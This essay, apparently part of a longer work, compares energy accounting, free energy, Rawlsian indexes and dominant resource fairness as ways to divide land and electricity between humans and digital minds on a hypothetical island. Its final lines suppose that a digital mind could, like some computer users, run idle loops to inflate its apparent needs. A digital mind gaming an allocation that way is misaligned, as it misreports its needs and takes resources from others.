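Humans and digital minds both need energy to think, though they differ in other needs, such as wheat and memory chips. Most other resources have substitutes. Rice can replace wheat, for example, and aluminium can replace copper in many cables. Nothing can fully replace energy, because any substitute would also have to supply energy. Energy can also substitute for many other resources. A desalination plant uses electricity to turn seawater into fresh water, and a mine with enough power can extract copper from poorer ore.

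Physics defines the joule without reference to anyone's wealth or tastes, so an engineer who measures the energy in a sack of rice gets the same answer whoever owns it. Energy is also easier to measure than compute, because a chip's rated speed depends on the size of the numbers it works on, while a meter on its power cable gives one reading.

### A century of energy accounting

Frederick Soddy, a British chemist who won a Nobel Prize for work on radioactivity, turned to economics in the 1920s. He argued that real wealth comes from a flow of energy and wears out, as food rots and machines rust. Debt is only a number, and at compound interest it can grow without limit. A society that mistakes debt for wealth will eventually promise more than its energy can produce. Soddy also compared sunlight to an income and coal to an inheritance that people can spend only once.

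The Technocracy movement, which peaked in North America during the Depression of the 1930s, wanted to abolish money rather than reform it as Soddy did. Its leaders included the engineer Howard Scott and the geologist M. King Hubbert, who later became famous for forecasting a peak in American oil production. Their planners would have measured all the energy that the continent's industry used in an accounting period, set some aside for public services and for maintaining equipment, and divided the rest equally among adults as "energy certificates". Each product's price would have been the amount of energy used to make it. The certificates would have carried their owner's name and expired at the end of the period, so that nobody could save or lend them, or build a fortune.

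On the island, certificates for the dam's output would leave humans with more power than they need and digital minds with too little, as dividing each resource equally did. Banning transfers does little harm among people with similar needs, but here the humans' surplus would expire unused. Certificates also assign no value to a field, because no industrial energy goes into making sunlight or soil, so the island would need a separate rule for land.

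The American ecologist Howard Odum followed the chain much further back, counting all the solar energy that went into making a thing, directly or indirectly. He called this total "emergy." A joule of beef has more emergy than a joule of grass, because the cow burned most of what it ate. By Odum's estimates, a joule of electricity from a coal-fired power station took well over 100,000 joules of sunlight, most of which fell on ancient swamps. Odum also estimated the emergy of people's work by their level of schooling, since years of education use a society's resources.

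Emergy is a reasonable record of the natural resources that went into a product, but it poorly measures how much the product's owner has. If one power station wastes twice as much fuel as another, each joule of its electricity has more emergy but runs a chip no better. If an official equalised emergy, anyone living near the wasteful station would get less electricity.

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen agreed with these scientists that economics had neglected physics, but rejected their measure. In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation* (1979), he attacked the "energetic dogma" that only energy matters and insisted that "matter matters, too". Metal wears away as rust and dust, which people would have to find and gather to reuse it. He proposed a new law of thermodynamics under which complete recycling is impossible. Critics such as the physicist Robert Ayres answered that the known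 laws allow people to recover any material, given enough energy.

That dispute is about what is possible in principle and doesn't affect the practical point. A digital mind stops running when its chips wear out, even if it has unlimited electricity and a future industry could have recovered every atom it needed.

*Energy and Energetics in Economic Theory*, a 1988 review essay, describes a succession of natural scientists who each believed they were the first to discover that energy is the only true economic value. Some never got beyond a crude theory, while others tried to measure energy and put the theory into practice. So many people reached the idea independently that there is some evidence it is appealing, but this doesn't show that it is true.

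### Why free energy is a better candidate

Humans and digital minds convert energy into less useful forms without changing the total amount. For example, when two kilowatts of electricity enter a digital mind's chips, two kilowatts of heat leave through the cooling water.

A rule that counted only energy would therefore be easy to cheat. Suppose an official on the island replaces a human's kilowatt of electricity with a kilowatt of heat in warm water from the digital minds' cooling system. Her share of energy is unchanged under the rule. She can use the water for a bath, but she can't run a pump or a lamp with it.

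Counting free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do useful work, shows that the swap is unequal. Nearly all the energy in electricity is free energy. Warm water can do work only by driving an engine as heat flows from it to cooler surroundings. If the water starts at 50°C and cools to an outside temperature of 20°C, even a perfect engine could turn only about 5% of the heat into work, so the human has exchanged 1,000 watts of free energy for about 50.

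Counting free energy instead of energy corrects the treatment of heat but makes little difference for most of the island's other resources. Almost all the chemical energy in food is free energy, and so is more than nine tenths of the energy in sunlight.

### What it costs to erase a bit

Free energy is also directly connected to computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer can't discard information without giving off heat. The minimum amount of heat follows from the laws of thermodynamics in a few steps.

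Entropy measures disorder. If a system is equally likely to be in any of W states, its entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. A memory bit whose value is unknown could be 0 or 1, so its entropy is k ln 2. Erasing the bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before. It then has only one possible state and an entropy of k ln 1, or zero, so erasing it lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2.

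By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Hence

Q ≥ kT ln 2

The bit has the same energy before and after, so this heat must come from work. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) derives the principle this way for a whole tape of random bits.

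At a room temperature of 300 kelvin (27°C), the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A digital mind running on 2 kilowatts could erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> bits a second. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* describes a calculation by Alec Litowitz, Nicholas Polson and Vadim Sokolov that applies the principle to a token, the unit of text that AI models handle. They count a token as 12 bits, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules per token, and find that present chips use roughly 50 quintillion times as much. The minimum therefore doesn't help an official decide how much power a digital mind needs today.

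Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, so it doesn't set one for thinking in general. A computer that never discards information has no such minimum for its ordinary steps, though it would still make occasional errors, and correcting them means erasing bits. Two digital minds that erase the same number of bits could therefore do very different amounts of thinking.

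### Negentropy and the temperature of the surroundings

Bennett and colleagues regard negentropy as the more fundamental resource. A system's negentropy is the gap between its present entropy and the maximum it could have with the same energy. Dividing this gap by k ln 2 expresses it in bits. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any temperature, because erasing moves entropy out of the memory and into a system that is still below its maximum entropy.

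For example, two tanks might each hold a kilogram of water, one at 80°C and the other at 20°C. An ideal engine running on the heat that flows between them could power a machine that erases about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits by the time both tanks reach 50°C. Mixing the water instead also brings it to 50°C with the same total energy, but it erases no bits and leaves no temperature difference to run the engine. Counting energy would not show this loss, because the total is the same either way.

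A blank memory also stores negentropy, although it may contain hardly any energy. Each blank bit can take in one bit of disorder from elsewhere.

The exchange rate is one for one at any temperature, although Landauer's minimum rises with temperature. The two differ because Landauer's minimum counts only the work and omits the cold surroundings that take in the heat. A joule of work erases a fifth more bits at 250 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, so access to somewhere cold is itself a resource. Bennett and colleagues, responding to a proposal that advanced civilisations should save their energy until the universe is colder, argue that today's universe already has plenty of places to put the disorder.

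Everyone on the island has the same air and sea around them, so the inhabitants rank in the same order whether we count free energy or negentropy. The rankings would differ if one digital mind lived in the Arctic and another in the tropics, because with equal shares of work, the Arctic mind could erase more bits.

Only an ideal machine can use every form of negentropy. A human can't live on the temperature difference between a hot tank and a cold one, or on firewood, even though firewood has about as much energy per kilogram as dry grain. The more kinds of resource a measure covers, the less an equal quantity guarantees that a particular mind can live on it.

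### Where the counting starts

A human on the island consumes about 0.1 kilowatts as food and 1 kilowatt as electricity, or about 1.1 kilowatts in total. A digital mind uses 2 kilowatts. On this count, each digital mind has almost twice as much energy as each human, and an official who wanted equal shares would take electricity away from the digital minds.

But growing the food took the sunlight on half a hectare, which at an average of 200 watts per square metre is 1,000 kilowatts. If all the electricity came from solar panels with 20% efficiency, each kilowatt of it would take 5 kilowatts of sunlight. A human would then use 1,005 kilowatts of sunlight and a digital mind 10, so the same official would conclude that humans have a hundred times too much.

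| What the count includes | Human | Digital mind | Human total divided by digital total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what runs the body or the chips | 0.1 kW | 2 kW | 0.05 |
| Food eaten plus all electricity | 1.1 kW | 2 kW | 0.55 |
| The sunlight behind both | 1,005 kW | 10 kW | about 100 |

The ratio changes by a factor of about 2,000 between the first row and the last, although nobody on the island has gained or lost anything. The boundary could be drawn even wider. The island's electricity comes from a dam, so one could also count the sunlight that evaporated the water behind it.

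Historical energy use gives no natural boundary for the human side either. *The computational power of a human society* (Wolpert and Harper, 2024) notes that the first humans harvested little more energy than their bodies burned. People today use between 10,000 and 100,000 kilocalories a day each, or roughly 0.5 to 5 kilowatts. Most of that goes into heating, transport and industry, and a rule would have to specify how much of it counts as part of a basic human life.

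When the island allowed panels, the sunlight counts were proportional to market prices. A human standard life cost the equivalent of 201 kilowatts of electricity and a digital one 2 kilowatts. Multiplying both by five gives the sunlight counts, 1,005 and 10. Prices were proportional to sunlight because landowners could choose between crops and panels, so a field's rent depended on how much sunlight it received. If the island divided all its sunlight equally and let people trade, the result would be the same as with equal incomes.

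If the island bans solar panels again, digital minds can't use the sunlight on a potato field, so a human who farms it takes nothing from them. With 50 hectares to spare, the market rent of land falls to zero, but the sunlight count for her field is still 1,000 kilowatts.

This suggests a sensible rule for where to start counting, which is to include energy only if somebody else could have used it. But applying the rule requires knowing what other people want and what their technology can do. Market prices are supposed to reflect that information, and energy accounting began as a way to do without it.

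### Altman's twenty years of food

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made an argument about this boundary in a public interview in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), the interviewer had mentioned claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a phone several times.

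In *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports Altman's reply that "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." Altman counts twenty years of life and all the food eaten in that time, as well as the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He thinks the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a human uses to answer it, and that on this basis AI has "probably" caught up in energy efficiency.

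If a person's first twenty years count as training, their food over that time supplies about 25 megawatt-hours, at the world's average food supply of 145 watts per person. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is as much energy as the food for about 12,000 people from birth to age twenty.

The number is much smaller if the human side includes more than food. The average American accounts for about 88,200 kilowatt-hours of energy a year across all uses. Grok 4's electricity matches the energy for the first twenty years of about 176 Americans, or more counting the fuel burned to make the electricity. With the sunlight boundary and the island's figures, it matches about nine people.

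The model's total can also grow, because the final training run is only the last step. Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release. If we count the 100 billion ancestors for humans, we should also count them for the model, because the people who wrote its training text and designed its chips needed those ancestors too.

Altman's second comparison concerns a single answer, and in 2025 he put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* gives 0.3, and *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) cites Google's figure of 0.24 for Gemini. A brain running on 20 watts uses 0.34 watt-hours in about a minute, and a whole body uses it in 14 seconds. Even counting only the brain's energy, a typical chatbot answer uses less than a person who takes more than a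 minute to answer. A long or difficult query can use much more.

TweakTown's *OpenAI boss says AI is energy efficient* objects that Altman counts a person's whole life but leaves out the model's training. His remark can also be read as excluding training on both sides, which would at least be consistent. Including the AI's training could matter, because Grok 4's training energy, spread over a trillion answers, comes to 0.31 watt-hours per answer, about as much as generating the answer itself.

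Other critics objected to the comparison rather than the arithmetic. Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho did not want technology equated with human beings. Wong (2026), in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity*, argued that living a life involves struggle, failure and wandering, and that generative AI exists to cut these out. The Irish Times (2026) found Altman's argument fairly banal as a defence of AI's energy use, but was troubled by the view of people it implied. Brake, in *The Metaphor is the Message*, pointed out that a model and a person could take equal resources to train without being equally valuable.

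Brake's point also applies to digital minds with moral claims. The energy used to make a mind does not determine how much it matters, just as a child who ate twice as much as another does not deserve twice the vote. Johar, in *The Future of Being Human, Quietly Being Defined?*, sees the dispute as being about what counts as a legitimate unit of comparison, and therefore as a basis for governing.

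Energy already spent on training is mostly irrelevant to sharing next year's electricity, because it can't be redistributed, just as the food a forty-year-old ate as a child can't be. Training energy becomes relevant when someone proposes to create a new mind. Twenty years of food produces one adult, whereas one training run can produce a model that runs in a million copies. If Grok 4 were a digital mind with that many copies, its training would come to 310 kilowatt-hours per copy, which a mind drawing 2 kilowatts would use in less than a week.

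### Published comparisons of humans and AI

Researchers have tried to compare humans and AI more carefully, usually by asking what it takes each to produce a page of text. None of these studies treats the AI as a mind with interests, but they are useful here because the researchers had to decide what to count and published the results.

Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, compared the carbon emissions of humans and AI. They assumed that a human writes 300 words an hour, a speed attributed to Mark Twain, and assigned the time spent writing a proportional share of the writer's annual emissions. They estimated that writing a 250-word page emits about 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for an American and about 180 for someone in India. They put a ChatGPT query at 2.2 grams, most of it from training, assuming that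 OpenAI retrained the model every month and served 10 million queries a day. AI's emissions per page were between 130 and 1,500 times lower. The comparison left out the emissions of the software engineers who built the systems and, by analogy, those of the writer's parents.

*Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024) also measured energy. Llama-3-70B, a mid-sized model of the time, used 0.020 kilowatt-hours to write a 500-word page. A human needed an hour and 40 minutes, and the paper counted the average American's home electricity use over that time, 0.85 kilowatt-hours, as the human's energy. By this measure, the human used 44 times as much energy as the model. Including every other use of energy in the United States raised the ratio to about 860, while using the average Indian's home electricity lowered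 it to 3.4. The comparison left out human education and did not count the model's training separately.

The ratios for the same page are even lower if the human side includes only the writer's body or brain. In an hour and 40 minutes, the body uses about 0.145 kilowatt-hours, seven times as much as the model, and the brain uses about 0.033, less than twice as much as the model. So the ratio ranges from under 2 to about 860 for the same writer, model and page.

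Ren and colleagues defend counting everything that supports the writer's life during working hours. They argue that an employer rents part of a person's life and pays a salary that supports all of it, so environmental accounts should cover all of it too. That seems right for the cost of labour, although the writer will go on eating and heating her home if a machine does the writing instead. It is also right for sharing resources, because the question there is what a mind needs to stay alive. But then the comparison should include everything that keeps a digital mind running, whether or not it is writing.

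Working out how much energy keeps one digital mind running raises a further problem. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, divides a brain's 20 watts by a normal speaking rate of about 200 words a minute and gets 6 joules per word. Language models on current hardware use less, but only because the hardware handles many requests in a batch. Moving a model's data through memory takes a lot of energy, and one pass can serve everyone in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token as

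E(b) ≈ (mb + k)/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy that each request adds and k is the fixed energy of loading the model (here k is not Boltzmann's constant).

Suppose m is 1 and k is 9, in arbitrary units. A digital mind running alone uses 10 units per token, but nine copies together use 2 each. If eight of them shut down, the ninth needs five times as much energy to think the same thoughts. A meter on the power cable shows only the total, so an official could divide the fixed energy equally among the copies, or assign it all to the first copy and count only 1 unit per token for each of the others.

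### Scarcity that an energy meter misses

Economists have a more basic objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on a boundary. The energy contained in a thing, or used to produce it, doesn't track its scarcity. Two fields may receive the same sunlight even though only one is beside a harbour. A surgeon and an apprentice use about the same amount of food energy in an hour. Counting the surgeon's longer training would increase the difference, but raising someone with a rare talent takes no more food than raising someone with a common one.

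Different forms of energy have different prices, which *Energy and Economic Theory* explains by the losses in converting one form into another. If conversion were cheap in both directions, the prices would stay close together, as they do for iron in different shapes. When conversion loses a lot and works in only one direction, buyers treat the two forms as separate commodities. A power station that saves fuel by using much more expensive equipment may be a bad investment even though it is physically more efficient.

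Chips are the most relevant case for digital minds. Chicago Booth reports that in mid-2024 the world had enough electricity for much more AI than it was using, but was short of chips and data centers. Copper may be the next constraint, because one very large data center can take up to 50,000 tons and a new mine takes 15 to 20 years to open. A buyer who cornered the supply of memory during the 2026 shortage would have looked no richer when measured by energy use until the chips were switched on.

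Defenders of energy accounting reply that energy and price match better than economists suppose. In 1980 the ecologist Robert Costanza traced energy through the American economy and found that the energy behind an industry's output corresponded closely to the output's dollar value. The match was strong only when Costanza also counted the energy that supported workers and government, so this result depended on the boundary too. Critics added that Costanza had traced energy between industries largely by following payments, which builds some of the agreement into the method. Even a good match across whole industries would be weak evidence that energy tracks the price of a single resource in a year of shortage.

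Another reply is that energy can make up for shortages of other resources. Suppose the lamps and crops in an indoor farm turn 1% of the electricity supplied into food energy. Feeding one person then takes 14.5 kilowatts and almost no land. Land can therefore be valued at the energy needed to do without it, which is far less than the 1,000 kilowatts of sunlight. But a hundred people would need 1,450 kilowatts, nearly five times what the dam supplies, and somebody would first have to build the farm. The reply works best where energy is plentiful and people have years to prepare.

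Market prices are not a perfect guide to scarcity either. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials of Ehrlich's choice would become cheaper after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich chose five, including copper, and ten years later he lost and paid Simon $576.07. Yet the investor Jeremy Grantham calculated in 2011 that Simon would have lost badly if the bet had run until then and covered all the most important commodities. Prices reflect what buyers and sellers expect, and those expectations can be wrong for decades about how much of something is left. An energy count avoids that error, but only because it leaves out most of what buyers and sellers are trying to estimate.

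## Comparing bundles without a single price

Energy is a poor measure of a potato field, though it works well for electricity, and a market price depends on what everyone else wants to buy. An official could instead record each inhabitant's land and power separately, then compare the whole bundles. An index is a rule that turns bundles of several resources into a single ranking of who has more.

Some bundles are easy to rank. A human with 0.6 hectares and 1.2 kilowatts has more than a neighbour with 0.5 hectares and 1 kilowatt. Ranking is harder when one party has more land and the other has more power, as happens on the island when everyone has one standard life. Suppose the ban on solar panels is back in force, so the two resources have no technical exchange rate.

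### Rawls and the list of primary goods

Philosophers ran into this problem while arguing about justice among humans. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off group, which he identified by counting "primary goods" instead of happiness. *The Indexing Problem* (Wolff, 2022) lists these as rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, and income and wealth, which a rational person wants whatever else they want. A society that offers at least as much of each primary good as another, and more of one, is the better choice. But if one society offers more income and less power than another, someone has to decide how much income makes up for the lost power.

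Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, quotes Rawls's attempts to limit the need for weights. In Rawls's theory, basic liberties and fair opportunity come first and everyone has them equally, so they need no weights. The remaining goods need weights only within the worst-off group, because better-off people usually have more of everything. To find those weights, Rawls proposed asking which mix of goods a representative member of the worst-off group would rationally prefer.

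On the island, that representative could be a human or a digital mind. If the representative is a human, a digital mind with 2 kilowatts and no land scores zero, even though it is living at its basic standard. If the representative is a digital mind, land doesn't count, so a starving human with 2 kilowatts and no land scores as well as a digital mind with the same power.

The economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that the method would work even among humans. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), he objected that weighing several primary goods against each other is in principle as hard as comparing people's happiness, which Rawls's list of primary goods was meant to avoid. Rawls partly conceded this in 1993. He assumed that all citizens need roughly the same kinds of primary goods to carry out their plans, and accepted that the index problem has no solution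 without some such assumption. The assumption does not hold across humans and digital minds, because they need different kinds of goods.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm suggested another basis for comparison, a deeper set of preferences that everyone shares and that covers personal characteristics as well as goods. To use it, an islander would have to say whether she would rather be a human with half a hectare and 1 kilowatt or a digital mind with 2 kilowatts. Rawls rejected the idea because citizens' conceptions of a good life are opposed and even incommensurable. Another difficulty on the island is that neither kind of mind may know what it is like to be the other.

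In 1990 the philosopher Richard Arneson turned Arrow's worry into a dilemma. If the index gives everyone the same weights, people with unusual aims are judged by someone else's idea of a good life. If the weights follow each person's own preferences, the index seems to become a measure of how well satisfied each person is, and Rawls's theory becomes the kind of welfare theory it was supposed to replace. Counting in standard lives has the same problem. Even though each kind of mind has its own list of needs, treating one human standard life as equal to one digital standard life means judging how well the two are doing.

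Common weights also have a practical drawback. Kaplow (2007), in *Primary Goods, Capabilities, . . . Or Well-Being?*, argues that when a theory measures people's situations by several kinds of means, departing from it can generally make everybody better off. Suppose an official on the island insists on splitting each resource equally, which gives each human 1.0 standard lives and each digital mind 0.75. If each human instead had 0.6 hectares and 1.2 kilowatts, and each digital mind had 1.8 kilowatts and no land, humans would have 1.2 standard lives and digital minds 0.9. Both groups would agree to the change, so Kaplow's objection should trouble people who care about freedom and consent as well as those who care about welfare.

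In 1988 the economist Douglas Blair found that the only indexes consistent with the rest of Rawls's argument were simple and unattractive ones, in which some primary goods matter on a radically different scale from others. An extreme index of this sort would rank the islanders by electricity and use land only to break ties. It would place a landless human with 2.1 kilowatts above a digital mind with 2 kilowatts, however much land the digital mind had.

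### When more of everything is not better

The economist Amartya Sen hoped to make some comparisons without assigning weights to resources. People who disagree about how much land is worth may still agree that more land is better than less. So it seems safe to say that anyone who has more of every resource than someone else is better off, whatever the weights. This principle is called dominance.

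Fleurbaey proves that dominance conflicts with respect for preferences, the principle that a party is better off with the bundle it would choose. An example with just one human and one digital mind on the island shows why.

1. A digital mind with 0.6 hectares and 1.1 kilowatts has more of both resources than a human with 0.5 hectares and 1 kilowatt. By dominance, the digital mind is better off than the human.
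2. The digital mind would rather have 0.1 hectares and 2 kilowatts, because that gives it a full standard life instead of 0.55 of one. It would therefore be better off with that bundle.
3. A human with 0.2 hectares and 2.1 kilowatts has more of both resources than a digital mind with 0.1 hectares and 2 kilowatts. By dominance, the human is now better off than the digital mind.
4. The human would rather have 0.5 hectares and 1 kilowatt, because 0.2 hectares is only two fifths of the land she needs. She would therefore be better off with the bundle she had in step 1.

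Each step moves to someone better off than the one before, but the last step returns to the human in step 1. She would have to be better off than herself, which is impossible, so at least one of the two principles must be given up.

The same contradiction arises whenever two parties rank even one pair of bundles in opposite order, provided dominance applies to all bundles. Agreeing that more is better is therefore not enough to avoid it. The parties would have to rank all bundles the same way, which would leave no index problem to solve.

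Dominance looks like the weaker principle here. In step 1 the digital mind has more of everything but in a mix that suits it badly, and an official could easily help it by swapping land for power. Fleurbaey gives the same diagnosis in general terms, and also shows that the contradiction returns when the index compares the sets of options open to each party instead of the bundles they hold. A badly chosen set of options does less harm than a badly chosen bundle, because the party can still choose its own mix, but there is no reason to ignore the parties' preferences when deciding what the set contains.

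The conflict also affects redistribution. Several writers, beginning with the philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1979, found that helping those who have less of everything can clash with the Pareto principle, which holds that a change is an improvement if everyone prefers it. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, show that the clash appears as soon as preferences differ slightly. Suppose a digital mind on the island has 0.6 hectares and 2 kilowatts, and a human has 0.4 hectares and 1 kilowatt. The digital mind has more of both, so an egalitarian official moves 0.4 kilowatts to the human. The digital mind falls from 1.0 standard lives to 0.8, but the human stays at 0.8 because she has too little land to use the extra power.

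### Scoring each party against a reference bundle

Arneson's dilemma leaves out a possibility, which Fleurbaey finds by separating three requirements that an index might have to meet:

- *Respect for preferences:* if a party finds two bundles equally good, the index gives it the same score with either.
- *Order only:* the index uses the order in which each party ranks bundles and no measure of how strongly it feels.
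- *Present satisfaction only:* the index uses how satisfied a party is with the bundle it has and ignores how satisfied it would be with any other.

An index has to score everybody the same if it respects preferences, uses only their order, and counts nothing except present satisfaction. When only the order matters, the numbers that express satisfaction are arbitrary, so we can renumber them until a rich human and a poor digital mind both have a satisfaction of 10. The index must then score the two as equally well off, because it counts nothing else. We could do the same with any two parties, so all of them tie.

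A useful index has to drop at least one requirement. Dropping respect for preferences leads to common weights, and dropping the order-only requirement leads to measuring welfare. These are the two sides of Arneson's dilemma. The remaining option is to let the index depend on how each party would rank bundles it does not have. In 1996, the economist John Roemer predicted that such an index might be possible, but he did not construct one.

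Pazner and Schmeidler (1978) supplied a suitable method in *Egalitarian equivalent allocations*. An official chooses a reference bundle containing some of each resource. For each party, the official finds the multiple of the reference bundle that the party would consider as good as what it has. The party with the higher multiple is better off, and a division is equal when everyone has the same multiple, even if nobody holds the reference bundle or anything like it.

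Suppose the reference is an equal split of the island, half a hectare and 1.5 kilowatts. A human with half a hectare and 1 kilowatt has one standard life, and the reference bundle would also give her one, so her score is 1.0. The digital mind with 0.6 hectares and 1.1 kilowatts has 0.55 standard lives, while the reference would give it 0.75, so its score is 0.73. It has more of both resources than the human but a lower score, and the circle in the four-step argument does not arise. Dominance still holds among multiples of the reference bundle. Anyone with exactly twice the reference scores higher than anyone with exactly one and a half times it, whichever kind of mind each has.

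To equalise scores on the island, let the reference bundle contain half a hectare and r kilowatts, where r is at least 1, and let λ be the multiple that everyone is to have. A human gets λ standard lives from λ reference bundles, because land limits her, and to live that well she needs λ kilowatts. A digital mind can use all the power in the bundles, so it needs λr kilowatts. With 3 kilowatts for each pair of one human and one digital mind,

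λ + λr = 3, so λ = 3/(1 + r)

| Reference bundle | Multiple everyone can have | Standard lives per human | Standard lives per digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ha and 1 kW | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 ha and 1.5 kW | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 ha and 2 kW | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The choice of reference bundle decides who gains. Extra power in the reference is worthless to a human without land to match, but every kilowatt is valuable to a digital mind. Adding power to the reference therefore raises the amount digital minds must receive to count as equal. With 4 kilowatts in the reference, humans would get 0.6 standard lives and digital minds 1.2. If the reference contained no land, every multiple of it would be as useless to a human as nothing, so a human could receive nothing and still count as equal.

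There is a case for each reference in the table. The bundle with 1 kilowatt is a human standard life, a natural choice for a human official. The bundle with 1.5 kilowatts is an equal split of the island's resources, which suits people who think everyone starts with a right to an equal share. The bundle with 2 kilowatts is the smallest that would keep either kind of mind at its basic standard. Pazner and Schmeidler's method removes the need to compare happiness, but it doesn't determine which reference to use. Fleurbaey would not count this as a failure. Rawls had said that building an index is a moral and practical problem rather than a scientific measurement, and choosing a reference bundle is a way to state the moral view openly.

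### Dominant resource fairness

Engineers have faced a similar problem in data centers, where many users share processors and memory. They used to divide each machine into slots with fixed amounts of both, then share out the slots. *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) describes how this left some users with resources they didn't need, because these came bundled with the ones they did, while other users were short of them.

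Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, proposed a rule that lets each user have a different mix. It works as follows:

1. For each user, work out what fraction of the common pool of each resource one of her tasks needs.
2. Find the resource with the largest fraction. This is her dominant resource, and the fraction of the pool she holds of it is her dominant share.
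3. Give users resources in the proportions they need, keeping everyone's dominant share equal, until something that they need runs out.

In practice, a program can approximate this by giving the next task to whichever user has the smallest dominant share.

The standard example has 9 processors, 18 gigabytes of memory and two users. Each of Ann's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, or 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is her dominant resource. Each of Bob's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, or 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so his dominant resource is processors. If Ann runs y tasks and Bob runs z, equal dominant shares require

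2y/9 = z/3

The processors run out first, when y + 3z = 9. Solving the two equations gives y = 3 and z = 2, so Ann has 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, and Bob has 6 processors and 2 gigabytes. This leaves 4 gigabytes unused. Each person has two thirds of the total supply of the resource that matters most to them.

A simpler rule would add up the fractions of each resource that a user holds and equalise these sums across users. The slides that accompany *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* illustrate the problem with this rule. In a cluster of 70 processors and 70 gigabytes, one user needs 2 processors and 2 gigabytes per task, and another needs 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. Equal sums give the first user 30 processors and 30 gigabytes, or 43% of each, which is less than she would get if the cluster were simply split in half.

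Dominant resource fairness avoids this. When everyone uses resources in fixed proportions, the rule has four properties:

- *Efficiency:* no other division would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.
- *Sharing guarantee:* everyone does at least as well as with an equal split of every resource.
- *No envy:* nobody would rather have another user's bundle.
- *Strategy-proofness:* nobody gains by lying about what they need.

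Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, explain why a user can't gain by lying. If a lie leaves the common dominant share the same or lower, the liar gets no more of the resource she needs most. If it raises the common share, everyone else gets more of the resource that had run out, which leaves less of it for her. They also point out that Ghodsi and colleagues had in effect rediscovered Pazner and Schmeidler's method, with an equal split of the pool as the reference bundle.

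### Dividing the island

A human standard life takes 0.5% of the island's land and 0.33% of its electricity, so land is a human's dominant resource. A digital standard life takes 0.67% of the electricity, so electricity is a digital mind's dominant resource. If everyone has a dominant share of 0.6%, each human gets 0.6 hectares and uses 1.2 kilowatts, while each digital mind gets 1.8 kilowatts. This uses all 300 kilowatts. Each human gets 1.2 standard lives and each digital mind gets 0.9, a fifth more than each would have with an equal split.

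An equal-income market, in which everyone starts with an equal split and may trade, produces a different result. Humans run short of power once they use 75 of the 100 hectares, so land is in surplus and its price is zero. Humans get extra land for free and have 1.5 standard lives, while digital minds are left with their 1.5 kilowatts, or 0.75 standard lives. When panels could turn land into power, the same equal incomes gave digital minds about a hundred times as many standard lives as humans, so the ban alone accounts for the change to a two-to-one advantage for humans.

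| Rule | Standard lives per human | Standard lives per digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of each resource, no trade | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Equal sums of resource shares | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Equal dominant shares | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Equal-income market | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Equal standard lives | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Requiring an absence of envy does little to narrow this list. A human would never swap her bundle for one without land, so she wouldn't envy a digital mind even if the digital minds took all 300 kilowatts and every human starved. Envy is a useful test between people who could live on each other's shares. Between humans and digital minds, the sharing guarantee protects the humans by keeping them at one standard life or more. Equal sums of resource shares fail to meet that guarantee, as they did in the cluster.

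Dominant shares are also flawed, because they depend on land nobody is using. If the sea covered half of the island, the remaining 50 hectares would still be enough to give every human one standard life. But a human's half hectare would now be 1% of the land instead of 0.5%. Equalizing dominant shares at 0.75% would give humans 0.75 standard lives and digital minds 1.125. With 75 hectares, both groups would have exactly one standard life. With 150 or more, humans would have 1.5 and digital minds 0.75, as in the market. A surveyor could therefore move electricity from digital minds to humans by reclassifying a swamp as usable land, without changing what anyone can grow.

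It also follows that digital minds can lose when the island gains land, which they have no use for. Ghodsi and colleagues list this as a general weakness. They report that no rule can be efficient, keep the sharing guarantee, and ensure that nobody's allocation shrinks when the pool grows.

### False needs and copies

People who share computers do lie about their needs. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. Some users ran loops just to keep the machines busy. A digital mind could do the same just as easily.

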